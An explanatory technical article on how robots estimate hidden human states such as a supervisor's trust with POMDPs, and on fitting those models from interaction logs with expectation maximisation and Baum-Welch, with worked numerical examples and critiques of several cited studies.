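# Robots That Plan Around Hidden Human States: Learning Models from Interaction Logs and Acting on Beliefs

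## What does it mean to plan around a state of mind the robot cannot see?

How well a person and a robot work together depends partly on things that no sensor measures, such as how much the person trusts the robot or how willing they are to help it. Roboticists call these hidden states. A robot plans around a hidden state by continually estimating it from what the person does, then choosing actions based on both that estimate and how each action is likely to change the person. Roboticists usually model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the state changes with the agent's actions and the agent sees it only through uncertain observations. The theory comes from operations research, and robotics also uses it for simpler uncertainties, such as where a robot is in a building.

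Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a case small enough to work through by hand. A simulated mobile robot with an arm takes objects off grocery shelves and drops them into a bin it carries, while a human supervisor watches through camera feeds. Some objects are easy to reach, and the hard ones have obstacles in the way. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks for help, in which case the supervisor collects the object by steering the arm with a joystick. If the robot tries alone, the supervisor can rely on it or take over with the joystick before it reaches the object. Without intervention, the robot succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones.

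The team earns 3 points when the robot collects an object alone and loses 4 when it fails. Asking for help earns 1 point, and an attempt that the supervisor interrupts earns nothing. If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, the average is therefore 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, a little better than asking. But supervisors sometimes interrupt. In the model the researchers fitted to their data, a supervisor with high trust relies on the robot for a hard object with probability 0.94, and one with low trust with probability 0.43. Trying alone is therefore worth about 1.18 points on average under high trust and 0.54 under low trust. Since asking is worth 1 point either way, the better choice for the next object depends on the supervisor's trust, which the robot cannot see.

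The robot could give the supervisor a questionnaire, but nobody wants to fill one in after every step of the task, and physiological measurement tends to involve equipment like an EEG cap. The robot therefore has to rely on the supervisor's behaviour.

### The parts of a POMDP

At step t the person is in state s_t, the robot takes action a_t, the person gives response o_t (called an observation in the formulas), and the state then moves to s_(t+1). In the object-collection task the hidden part of the state is trust, which is either high or low. The visible parts are whether the current object is easy or hard and how the previous trial went, which the researchers call the supervisor's experience and label either reliable or faulty. With two values for each of these three parts, there are eight states. The robot has two actions, trying alone and asking for help, and the supervisor has two responses,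 relying on the robot and stepping in.

Two sets of probabilities relate these elements. The observation model, P(o_t | s_t, a_t), gives the chance of each response for each state and robot action, such as the 0.94 and 0.43 above. The transition model, P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t), gives the chance of each next state, given the current state and the robot's action. A POMDP also has a reward function, here built from the points, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Mangalindan and colleagues set the discount at 0.99, so a point earned ten objects later is worth about 0.90 of a point earned now. Finally, a POMDP has a starting estimate of the state, which in their fitted model is a 0.82 probability that a new supervisor begins with high trust.

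In the standard account, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the observation depends on the state after the action. For a supervisor, it is more natural to have the observation depend on the state before the action, since they decide whether to step in based on the trust they bring to the trial. The choice is a matter of convenience, since Kaelbling and colleagues note that the two versions have the same expressive power, although converting one into the other can require more states.

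Some of the model's content comes from decisions the researchers made before fitting it. They count a trial as a faulty experience when a supervisor steps in unasked, just as if the robot had dropped the object, because they reason that the supervisor must have expected a failure. Interventions and real failures therefore share the same transition probabilities. A request for help counts as reliable on a hard object and as faulty on an easy one, which the robot should manage by itself.

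A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the robot can find itself in. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. For example, when the robot tries a hard object alone, it may earn points, the supervisor's reaction is evidence about their trust, and the outcome raises or lowers that trust. Asking for help can also change the supervisor's trust, but their response carries no information about it, because they take the joystick whatever they think of the robot.

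### The belief and its update

The robot cannot observe the state, so its policy has to work from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything the robot has seen. With two trust levels, the belief is a single number b, the probability that trust is high. The robot may have good reason to act differently when its supervisor's trust is almost certainly high (b = 0.97) than when it is only slightly more likely to be high than low (b = 0.55). A single best guess would be simpler to store, but it would treat these two cases alike.

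After each trial the robot updates the belief in two steps. The correction step applies Bayes' rule to the response:

c_t(s) = P(o_t | s, a_t) · b_t(s) / Σ_x P(o_t | x, a_t) · b_t(x)

The sum in the denominator runs over all values x of the hidden state and makes the corrected probabilities c_t add up to 1. The prediction step then moves the corrected belief forward through the transition model:

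b_(t+1)(s′) = Σ_s P(s′ | s, a_t, e_t) · c_t(s)

Here e_t is the experience the trial produced. The correction concerns the trust the supervisor had when they responded, and the prediction the trust they will bring to the next trial.

Suppose the first object is hard, the robot tries it alone, and the supervisor steps in. The chance of stepping in is 1 − 0.94 = 0.06 under high trust and 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 under low trust. Weighted by the prior, these give 0.82 × 0.06 = 0.049 and 0.18 × 0.57 = 0.103, so the corrected belief in high trust is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.103), or about 0.32. After one intervention, low trust is more likely than high trust. In the prediction step, high trust persists after a faulty experience on a hard object with probability 0.67, and low trust becomes high with probability 0.12, so the new belief is 0.32 × 0.67 + 0.68 × 0.12, or about 0.30.

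If the supervisor relies on the robot instead, the weights are 0.82 × 0.94 = 0.771 and 0.18 × 0.43 = 0.077, and the corrected belief is about 0.91. Whether the robot then succeeds gives no further evidence about the trust that the supervisor started with, because its success rate is the same for a trusting and a distrustful supervisor who both leave it alone. The outcome affects only the prediction of the supervisor's trust at the next step. After a success, high trust stays high with probability 1 and low trust turns high with probability 0.64, so the belief rises to about 0.97. After a failure, it falls to about 0.62.

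| Event on a hard object, starting from b = 0.82 | Belief after correction | High trust stays high | Low trust turns high | Belief for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries, supervisor steps in | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Robot tries, supervisor relies, robot succeeds | 0.91 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Robot tries, supervisor relies, robot fails | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Robot asks for help | 0.82 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

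The correction step is the standard filter, and it changes the belief considerably here. The update formula that Mangalindan and colleagues print contains only the prediction. Used alone, it would put the belief at 0.57 both after an intervention and after a failure that the supervisor did not interrupt, since both count as faulty. With the correction, the belief is 0.30 after the intervention and 0.62 after the failure. That seems closer to common sense, because a supervisor who let the robot try has shown some trust, even if the attempt then went badly.

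With easy objects, supervisors rely on the robot with probability 1 under high trust and 0.97 under low trust, so an act of reliance barely moves the belief that trust is high (from 0.820 to 0.824). But if high trust means relying with probability exactly 1, a single intervention on an easy object proves that trust is low and drops the belief to zero, even when the supervisor only nudged the joystick by accident. Such interventions were rare in the data, at about 0.6% of the robot's solo attempts on easy objects, and an engineer would probably replace the 1 with something like 0.99 before using the filter on real people. Successes on easy objects also don't help win trust back, because in the fitted model low trust stays low after them with probability 1.

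The second decimal in these figures is unreliable. The researchers put the uncertainty of the 0.43 at about 0.15 and that of the 0.12 at 0.30, possibly because the model had trouble capturing the low-trust state. Moving the 0.43 up or down by 0.15 gives a corrected belief after an intervention of between 0.28 and 0.39. Raising the 0.12 to 0.42 changes the belief for the next trial from 0.30 to 0.50. The direction of each update is fairly reliable, but the sizes of the updates that involve low trust are rough estimates.

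### Hidden Markov models, IOHMMs and POMDPs

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is the simplest of the three. It has a hidden state that changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and produces an output at each step, also with fixed probabilities. An HMM of the supervisor would describe a person whose trust drifts between high and low on its own and who steps in more often when it is low. Such a model, fitted to a record of interventions, might even reproduce how they cluster in time. But it could not connect a loss of trust with a dropped object, because it does not include anything the robot does.

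An input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM) adds that connection. Bengio and Frasconi introduced it in the 1990s, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, as a kind of recurrent neural network, and tested it on learning formal grammars from example strings. Both the transitions and the outputs depend on an input at each step; without the inputs, the model is an ordinary HMM. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) defines it in the form that trust researchers use, with three sets of probabilities: one for the initial state, one for the transitions given the input, and one for the outputs given the state and the input. For the supervisor, the inputs are the robot's action, the difficulty of the object and the experience, and the output is relying or stepping in. The table above in effect describes such a model for hard objects, with transition probabilities that depend on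 the robot's action and on whether the experience counted as reliable or faulty. But an IOHMM contains no reward, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer asking for help over trying alone.

A POMDP turns the IOHMM's description of the person into a decision problem. Mangalindan and colleagues explain that the robot's own action becomes something to choose, while the inputs it does not choose, such as whether the next object is hard, become part of the state and get their own probabilities. With the points and the discount factor added, one can ask which policy earns the most over time. The fitted probabilities carry over unchanged, so any mistake in the IOHMM's model of the person becomes a mistake in the problem the planner solves.

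### What the Markov assumption says about a person

The M in all three models' names stands for Markov. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and the present action or input. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the present state. This is almost trivially true of a robot in a corridor, whose next position depends on where it is and how it moves, not on how it got there. For a person, it is a substantive psychological claim. It implies that two supervisors with the same trust level who have just watched the same event are equally likely to trust the robot on the next trial, even if one has seen twenty clean successes and the other has seen three failures and a lucky recovery.

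In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) start from a person who may use the entire history of the interaction to decide what to do. Because this history grows without limit and makes planning extremely hard, they replace it with trust, which they call "a compact approximation of the interaction history". The approximation makes the computation feasible, but whether it is accurate enough has to be tested, and a finding in their own review of earlier work counts somewhat against it. In experiments by Desai and colleagues, robot failures early in a session led to much lower trust than later failures did. In the two-level model, however, a failure on a hard object has the same effect on a trusting supervisor whether it comes on trial 2 or trial 60.

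With the fitted numbers, one good trial can almost cancel the effect of a bad one. After the intervention in the example, the belief was 0.30. Suppose the next object is also hard, but this time the supervisor relies on the robot and the robot succeeds. The correction raises the belief to 0.48 and the prediction raises it to 0.81, almost where it began. Some supervisors may well be like that, but others might stay wary for a while.

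The robot's memory is distinct from the person's. The robot's belief reflects the whole interaction log, the recorded sequence of robot actions, circumstances and responses, because each update starts from the result of the last. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that if it is computed properly, further details about the past would add no information about the present state. This result holds within the model, but if real people hold grudges that the two trust levels cannot represent, the log contains useful information that the belief omits.

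The standard fix is to enlarge the state, for instance by adding a third trust level or a variable for whether the robot has failed recently. In principle, this can restore the Markov property for almost any kind of memory, but each addition multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate. Mangalindan and colleagues observe that most trust models of this type stay with two levels because larger ones need more data and more computation to find a policy.

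### From hand-written models to fitted ones

The designers of early systems chose the probabilities themselves. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, a survey by Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), begins its account of human-robot interaction with Pearl, a robot that guided nursing home residents to their appointments and answered questions about things like the weather. Pearl's belief covered location and status. A system that was not a robot modeled hidden psychology more fully. In *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009) mounted a camera over a sink and had a computer decide when to prompt the person at the tap and when to call a caregiver. Their POMDP had 207,360 states and included hidden variables for the person's awareness, the kind of prompt they respond to and their level of dementia. The researchers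 specified the model by hand from what they knew of the task. A hand-written model can be that large because nobody has to collect enough data to estimate it, whereas the fitted trust model has eight states.

Researchers gradually began using data to build models of hidden human states. Broz (2008), in *Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, treated people's intentions as the hidden state for a robot that shares elevators with them and for a simulated car that tries to turn left ahead of oncoming traffic. An expert designed the structure of these models, and recordings of people doing the same task supplied part of the content. Broz, Nourbakhsh and Simmons (2011), in *Designing POMDP Models of Socially Situated Tasks*, similarly used hand-written rules to define how actions, behaviour and intentions relate, then adjusted the transition probabilities with data from pairs of humans. One weakness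 of learning from human pairs is that a person may treat a robot differently from how they treat another person.

By 2018 researchers were fitting the human part of the model to records of people interacting with the robot itself. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people, who cleared a table with a robot online and rated their trust after every object, to learn how trust changes and how it affects the choice to intervene. The usual fitting procedure, the Baum-Welch algorithm, needs the number of hidden states in advance, so the designer usually chooses it. *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (2018) proposes a Bayesian method that infers this number from the data. Some researchers deliberately kept the hidden part simple. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) assumes that the person's intention stays the same for a whole interaction,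 which makes the planning problem easier to solve.

Lauri and colleagues found that experts still typically specify the models in this field, wholly or in part. In the object-collection study, for example, the researchers chose the two trust levels and the rule that an intervention counts as a failure. Planning also remains approximate in more physical interactions. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) recommends the POMDP as the natural form for a humanoid that must work out what its partner intends while the two carry something together. But beliefs in such tasks are often continuous and high-dimensional, so working systems tend to pair a fast Bayesian filter with a controller that plans a short way ahead. With two trust levels, an ordinary computer can handle the planning, and estimating the probabilities is harder. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated theirs from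 the logs of 33 supervisors using an extended version of Baum-Welch, and did not use the trust questionnaires in the fit.

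## How does expectation maximisation fit a model of the hidden state from logs?

A log of the object-collection task records everything the model needs except the supervisor's trust. If it also recorded trust, fitting the model would only require counting. For example, to estimate how often trust stays high after the robot drops an object, one would take every trial in which a supervisor with high trust saw a drop and calculate the share in which trust was still high on the next trial.

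The log doesn't record trust, so it directly shows only averages over the trust levels. In the data that Mangalindan and colleagues collected, supervisors stepped in on 18.5% of the robot's solo attempts at hard objects, so they relied on it 81.5% of the time. The fitted reliance probabilities of 0.94 under high trust and 0.43 under low trust reproduce this average if trust is high about 76% of the time, but 0.90 and 0.60 reproduce it just as well if trust is high 72% of the time. The order of events can separate the two explanations. If interventions come in runs that tend to begin after failures, a model with two clearly different and fairly persistent trust levels will predict the log better than one in which the levels hardly differ.

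If the logs recorded the hidden states, the model's probabilities could be estimated by counting, but inferring the states with Bayes' rule requires those probabilities. Expectation maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to calculate how likely each hidden state was at each step. It then adds up fractional counts, so a step that was 70% likely to be high trust adds 0.7 to the high-trust count and 0.3 to the low-trust count. EM calculates new probabilities from these counts and repeats the process until the probabilities stop changing.

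For hidden Markov models, this procedure is called the Baum-Welch algorithm. *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains* (Baum and Petrie, 1966) began the work on estimating such models, and in 1970 Baum, Petrie, Soules and Weiss published the argument that each round improves the fit. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) named EM and showed that the same argument applies to almost any kind of incomplete data, including censored measurements and factor analysis. Dempster, Laird and Rubin credit Baum's group with the central theorem, though "apparently without recognition of the broad generality of their argument". *Input-output HMMs for sequence processing* (Bengio and Frasconi, 1996) applied EM to models with inputs by treating the path of hidden states as the missing data. Its model gives each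 state its own small neural network, but a robot with only a few possible actions can use a table of probabilities for each action instead.

### The likelihood of a log

Take the log of one person over N steps. In the formulas below, a_t stands for the robot's action together with any recorded circumstances that affect the transition, such as the difficulty of the object and the experience. The parameters, written θ, are the starting probabilities π(s), the observation model P(o | s, a) and the transition model P(s′ | s, a). If the person went through the states s_1, …, s_N, the probability of that path together with the responses is

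P(path, responses | θ) = π(s_1) · Π_(t=1..N) P(o_t | s_t, a_t) · Π_(t=1..N−1) P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

The likelihood L(θ) is the sum of this expression over all possible paths. EM searches for the θ that maximises the sum of log L(θ) over everyone in the data.

The formula takes the robot's actions as given and includes no probability for them. This is valid if the robot chose its actions at random or from information in the log, because the probability of its choice is then the same whatever the person's hidden state. In the object-collection study, the robot asked for help at random, with probability 0.10 on easy objects and 0.33 on hard ones.

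Summing over paths directly is hopeless, since a log of 71 trials with two trust levels has 2^71 of them, more than 10^21. The forward recursion gets the same sum in a few hundred multiplications:

α_1(s) = π(s) · P(o_1 | s, a_1)

α_(t+1)(s′) = P(o_(t+1) | s′, a_(t+1)) · Σ_s α_t(s) · P(s′ | s, a_t)

Here α_t(s) is the joint probability of the responses up to step t and of state s at that step. Adding up α_N(s) over the states gives L. Dividing α_t(s) by its sum over the states gives c_t(s), the corrected belief from the previous section, so a robot that tracks its belief during a task is running the forward recursion as it works. In long logs the α values become too small for a computer to store accurately, so programs rescale them at every step. In *depmixS4*, a guide to software for fitting such models in the statistical language R, Visser and Speekenbrink get the log-likelihood by adding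 up the logarithms of the scaling factors.

During the task, the robot has only past responses to go on. Someone fitting a model afterwards has the whole log, and later responses are evidence about earlier states. For example, if a supervisor relies on the robot once and then steps in twice, their trust may already have been low on the first trial. The backward recursion brings in this evidence, starting from the end of the log:

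β_N(s) = 1

β_t(s) = Σ_(s′) P(s′ | s, a_t) · P(o_(t+1) | s′, a_(t+1)) · β_(t+1)(s′)

β_t(s) is the probability of all responses after step t if the person is in state s at step t. Multiplying α by β therefore gives the joint probability of the whole log and of state s at step t, and dividing by L turns it into a probability of the state given the log. The same reasoning works for a pair of successive states:

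γ_t(s) = α_t(s) · β_t(s) / L

ξ_t(s, s′) = α_t(s) · P(s′ | s, a_t) · P(o_(t+1) | s′, a_(t+1)) · β_(t+1)(s′) / L

γ_t(s) is the smoothed probability of state s, and ξ_t(s, s′) is the smoothed probability of the transition from s to s′. The expectation step, or E-step, computes both for every time step.

### Counting with probabilities

The maximisation step, or M-step, chooses new parameters. If the path were known, one would maximise the logarithm of the path formula above. Since it is not, EM maximises the average of that logarithm over all paths, weighting each path by its probability given the log and the old parameters. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the average, which Dempster and colleagues write as Q, becomes

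Q(θ | θ_old) = Σ_s γ_1(s) · log π(s) + Σ_t Σ_s γ_t(s) · log P(o_t | s, a_t) + Σ_(t<N) Σ_(s,s′) ξ_t(s, s′) · log P(s′ | s, a_t)

The starting probabilities, the observation model and the transition model each appear in only one of these sums, so one can maximise the sums separately. All of them come down to the same small problem: choose probabilities p_k that add up to 1 so that Σ_k n_k · log p_k is as large as possible. At the maximum n_k / p_k has to be the same for every k, which means that each p_k is n_k divided by the total. The new parameters are therefore ratios of expected counts:

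P_new(s′ | s, a) = Σ_(t<N, a_t=a) ξ_t(s, s′) / Σ_(t<N, a_t=a) γ_t(s)

P_new(o | s, a) = Σ_(a_t=a, o_t=o) γ_t(s) / Σ_(a_t=a) γ_t(s)

π_new(s) = γ_1(s)

With logs from several people, the sums run over all of them, and π_new is the average of γ_1 across people. The only difference from the Baum-Welch algorithm is the condition a_t = a, which keeps a separate count for each action. When the robot drops a hard object, that trial counts only toward the transition table for failures on hard objects. Mangalindan and colleagues had 2,343 trials (71 from each of 33 supervisors) to divide among six such tables, which cover success, failure and asking for help on easy and on hard objects. The tables for rare events are therefore estimated from few trials.

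### One iteration by hand

Suppose a supervisor relies on the robot on one trial and intervenes on the next two. For simplicity, the robot takes the same action each time, and the transition probabilities do not depend on how the trial went. The initial guess is that trust starts high with probability 0.8, stays high from one trial to the next with probability 0.9, and changes from low to high with probability 0.2. Under the same guess, the supervisor relies on the robot with probability 0.9 when trust is high and 0.4 when it is low.

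The forward recursion starts with 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for high trust and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for low trust. At step 2 the value for high trust is 0.1 × (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2) = 0.0664, where 0.1 is the chance that a trusting supervisor intervenes. The backward recursion starts from 1 at step 3. At step 2 it gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15 for high trust and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50 for low trust, so another intervention at step 3 is more than three times as likely if trust is low at step 2.

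| Step | Response | α, high trust | α, low trust | β, high trust | β, low trust | Smoothed probability of high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies | 0.7200 | 0.0800 | 0.0435 | 0.2430 | 0.617 |
| 2 | Intervenes | 0.0664 | 0.0816 | 0.1500 | 0.5000 | 0.196 |
| 3 | Intervenes | 0.0076 | 0.0432 | 1 | 1 | 0.150 |

The likelihood is the sum of the last two α values, 0.0508. The smoothed probability of high trust at step 1 is 0.72 × 0.0435 / 0.0508 = 0.617. Based on the first response alone, it would be 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, but the two later interventions lower it.

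For the transition model, the probability that trust was high at both step 1 and step 2 is 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.15 / 0.0508 = 0.191. For steps 2 and 3 it is 0.0664 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0508 = 0.118. Their sum, 0.309, is the expected number of transitions from high to high. The expected number of transitions that start from high trust is 0.617 + 0.196 = 0.813, which leaves out step 3 because no step follows it. The new probability that high trust stays high is 0.309 / 0.813 = 0.380.

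The observation model update uses all three steps. The supervisor relied on the robot only at step 1, so the new reliance probability under high trust is 0.617 / (0.617 + 0.196 + 0.150) = 0.641. Under low trust it is 0.383 / (0.383 + 0.804 + 0.850) = 0.188.

| Parameter | Initial guess | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Trust starts high | 0.8 | 0.617 |
| Relies under high trust | 0.9 | 0.641 |
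| Relies under low trust | 0.4 | 0.188 |
| High trust stays high | 0.9 | 0.380 |
| Low trust turns high | 0.2 | 0.031 |

With the new parameters the likelihood is 0.239, nearly five times what it was, and a second iteration raises it to about 0.46. It can be as high as 1, with a model in which trust always starts high, drops after the first trial and never recovers, and in which supervisors always rely on the robot when trust is high and always intervene when it is low. That model predicts these three responses perfectly but describes a person very poorly. Fitting one set of parameters to the logs of many people makes such overfitting much harder, but it assumes that the same probabilities apply to all of them.

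### Why the likelihood never falls

In the second iteration the reliance probability under high trust goes back up, from 0.641 to 0.81. Single parameters can move back and forth like this, but the likelihood cannot fall. For any new parameters θ,

log [L(θ) / L(θ_old)] = log E[P(path, responses | θ) / P(path, responses | θ_old)] ≥ Q(θ | θ_old) − Q(θ_old | θ_old)

The E is an average over paths, weighted by their probabilities given the log and the old parameters. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a case of Jensen's inequality. The M-step picks the θ with the largest Q, so the right-hand side is never negative, and the log-likelihood rises by at least as much as Q does. In the worked example, Q rises by 1.34 and the log-likelihood by 1.55.

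Dempster and colleagues point out that the argument holds for any θ that raises Q, even if it does not maximise Q. They call a procedure that chooses such a θ a generalised EM algorithm. It is useful when the M-step has no simple formula, as with the neural networks of Bengio and Frasconi.

EM converges more slowly when more information is missing. Dempster and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with genetic data on 197 animals, where only the split of one of four categories into two is missing. Each iteration cuts the remaining error by a factor of about 7.5. In a hidden Markov model, the state is missing at every step, so convergence can take much longer. When Visser and Speekenbrink fit a two-state model to 439 response times from one participant in a psychology experiment, EM needs 68 iterations.

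### Local optima, restarts and priors

Each EM iteration raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the point where EM stops need not have the highest likelihood. The three-trial log gives an extreme example. Suppose the initial guess treats the two trust levels alike, with every probability at 0.5. The smoothed probability of high trust is then 0.5 at every step. The M-step sets reliance to 1/3 for both levels, since the supervisor relied on the robot in one trial out of three. The likelihood is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. Further iterations change nothing, so EM stays at a model that in effect has only one state, although models with much higher likelihoods exist.

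This stopping point is a saddle, where the likelihood rises in some directions but not in others. Dempster and colleagues note that a small random push is enough to move EM away from a saddle, which is one reason to start from random values. A local maximum is harder to escape because EM returns to it after a small push. In a trust log, for example, the hidden state might represent a lasting difference between cautious and confident supervisors, even though a model in which trust changes after failures would fit better. To reach the better model, EM would have to pass through models halfway between the two, which could fit worse than either.

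The usual remedy is to run EM many times from different random starting values and keep the result with the highest likelihood. In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with logs from 540 people who played an online game alongside a robot. In each round, either the person or the robot became trapped and the other could attempt a rescue. The hidden state was the person's willingness to help. The researchers tried models with two to five states, with 30 random restarts for each, and got the highest log-likelihood, −560.23, with four states.

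That result suggests that 30 restarts were too few for the largest model. A five-state model can reproduce any four-state model exactly by giving two of its states identical probabilities, so its highest possible likelihood on the same logs cannot be lower. If the researchers compared likelihoods on the logs they used for fitting, as seems to be the case, EM did not find the best five-state model. It may not have found the best four-state model either, though smaller models are generally easier to fit.

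EM also cannot change a probability once its estimate is exactly zero. If the estimated probability of low trust turning high is zero, the expected number of such transitions is also zero, so the estimate stays at zero. Even from sensible starting values, estimates can drift to 0 or 1 when the data contain few or no counterexamples. This may be why some of the fitted probabilities in the object-collection study are exactly 1.

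A Dirichlet prior can prevent this. It is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and in the M-step it works like a number of imaginary observations. If its parameter is d for every outcome, the new estimate becomes

p_k = (n_k + d − 1) / Σ_j (n_j + d − 1)

With d = 2, every outcome gets one imaginary observation. In the worked example, this changes the reliance probability under low trust from 0.188 to (0.383 + 1) / (2.037 + 2) = 0.343. The change is large because the log has only three trials. With hundreds of trials, the imaginary observations would barely change the estimate but would still keep it away from 0 and 1. Dempster and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds with a prior. If we add the logarithm of the prior to Q, EM raises the likelihood multiplied by the prior.

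Zahedi and colleagues write that they initialised EM with Dirichlet priors with parameter 1. Setting d = 1 in the formula adds nothing to the counts, so this prior does not protect against zeros. They may instead mean that they drew the random starting values from this distribution, which treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely. A prior with d = 1 also makes sense of Mangalindan and colleagues' description of Baum-Welch as a maximum a posteriori method, which maximises the likelihood times a prior. The standard algorithm maximises the likelihood alone, but the two are the same when the prior is flat.

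### Steps without a response

In the rescue game, the robot learns about the person's willingness to help only when the robot is trapped. When the person is trapped, the robot decides whether to free them, and the log has no response from the person for that round. Every participant played five rounds, three with the robot trapped and two with the person trapped, so each log has three responses and two gaps.

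When an observation is missing, EM replaces P(o_t | s_t, a_t) with 1 in both recursions. Visser and Speekenbrink justify this by explaining that, without new information, the corrected belief should equal the predicted one. Suppose the response at step 2 of the worked example is missing. Without the factors for an intervention, the forward values at that step become 0.664 and 0.136, and the smoothed probability of high trust rises from 0.196 to 0.594. It is still below the 0.83 predicted from step 1 alone, because the intervention at step 3 is also evidence about step 2.

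In the M-step, a round without a response adds nothing to the counts for the observation model, but it still adds to the counts for the transition model. This matters in the rescue game because the robot always chooses whether to help in a round without a response. The model can therefore learn about the effect of being helped only from what people do in other rounds. Some participants were trapped in the first two rounds and could help the robot only in the last three. For them, the first evidence about the effect of the robot's first decision comes after its second decision.

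Ignoring the missing responses in this way is safe only if whether a response is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Dempster and colleagues state this as a condition for applying EM to accidental gaps in data. The rescue game satisfies it, since a schedule fixed in advance determined who was trapped in each round. A log that lost data whenever an annoyed participant quit would violate it. Requests for help in the object-collection task need no special treatment, because the supervisor's response to them does not depend on trust and the factor is already 1.

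The formula that Zahedi and colleagues print for transitions into a round without a response needs careful reading. In the notation used here it is

ξ_t(s, s′) = b_t(s) · P(s′ | s, a_t) · β_(t+1)(s′) / β_t(s)

The standard formula, with the missing observation factor set to 1, is

ξ_t(s, s′) = α_t(s) · P(s′ | s, a_t) · β_(t+1)(s′) / L

By definition γ_t(s) = α_t(s) · β_t(s) / L, so α_t(s) / L equals γ_t(s) / β_t(s). Substituting this gives

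ξ_t(s, s′) = γ_t(s) · P(s′ | s, a_t) · β_(t+1)(s′) / β_t(s)

The printed formula is therefore correct if b_t(s) means the smoothed probability γ_t(s). But elsewhere in the paper, b_t is the robot's belief during the game, which uses only past responses. In the example with the missing second response, the smoothed probability of high trust at step 1 is 0.795, and the probability of a transition from high to high is 0.580. If the robot's belief of 0.90 replaces the smoothed probability, the formula gives 0.657 for that transition. The four transition probabilities still add up to 1, so a programmer might not notice the error, but the likelihood would no longer be guaranteed to rise. The researchers say that their E-step follows the standard forward-backward computation, so the problem is probably only in the notation.

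### Response times and the genetic algorithm

The responses so far have all been choices between two options, but Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, also used response times. Their participants searched buildings for gunmen in a simulation, and a robot recommended light or heavy armour for each building. The researchers inferred trust from whether participants followed the recommendation, and workload from how long they took to decide. They assumed that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time, so they could fit two separate models.

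The researchers fitted the trust model with an extended Baum-Welch algorithm. They considered this "infeasible" for the workload model because response times are continuous and do not follow a normal distribution. Most responses are fairly quick and a few are very slow, so they modelled response times with an ex-Gaussian distribution, which is the distribution of the sum of a normal and an exponential variable. Its three parameters are the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the normal part and the mean τ of the exponential part. They fitted the workload model with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate parameter settings and repeatedly combines and randomly alters the better ones. In the fitted model, the average response time is 0.70 seconds under low workload and 2.97 seconds under high workload.

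EM could have done this. The forward and backward recursions need only a number for how well each response fits each state, and a probability density supplies one as easily as a table does. The transition counts stay the same. Only the M-step for the response times changes, because the best μ, σ and τ are no longer simple ratios. For each workload level s, one has to maximise

Σ_t γ_t(s) · log f(o_t; μ_s, σ_s, τ_s)

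where f is the ex-Gaussian density. This is an ordinary fitting problem with three unknowns and weighted data, which a standard numerical optimiser can solve. It need not even find the exact maximum, since any improvement in Q keeps the likelihood from falling.

Another way is to treat the normal and exponential parts of each response time as further missing data. If both parts were known, the best μ and σ would be the weighted mean and standard deviation of the normal parts, and the best τ the weighted mean of the exponential parts. The E-step must then compute the expected values of the parts and of their squares, for which formulas exist.

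Methods for continuous responses existed before 2020. In the 1980s, Juang, Levinson and Sondhi extended the estimation method to sums of Gaussians for speech recognition in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Multivariate Mixture Observations of Markov Chains*. Visser and Speekenbrink's guide, first published in 2010, includes a worked example that fits a two-state model to response times and accuracy from the psychology experiment mentioned above, treating the response times as ex-Gaussian. EM converges after 43 iterations with a log-likelihood of −232.3, compared with −255.5 for the same model with normally distributed response times.

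The genetic algorithm may still have fitted the model well. It maximises the same likelihood, which the forward recursion can compute for any candidate, and it may depend less on a lucky start because it searches from many points. But it isn't guaranteed to improve at every step, and it doesn't use the structure that lets EM update the transition probabilities by counting. Running EM from the genetic algorithm's best solution would have been a simple check, since EM could only have raised the likelihood or left it unchanged.

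The choice of data may matter more here than the choice of algorithm. Akash and colleagues removed 25 of their 221 participants for having at least one response time above about 40 seconds, which the researchers took as a sign of inattention. That is a reasonable suspicion in an unsupervised online study, but slow responses are also the model's only evidence of high workload. If some of those participants were struggling with the task, the fit would underestimate how slow people become under high workload.

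## How much about a person can such logs determine?

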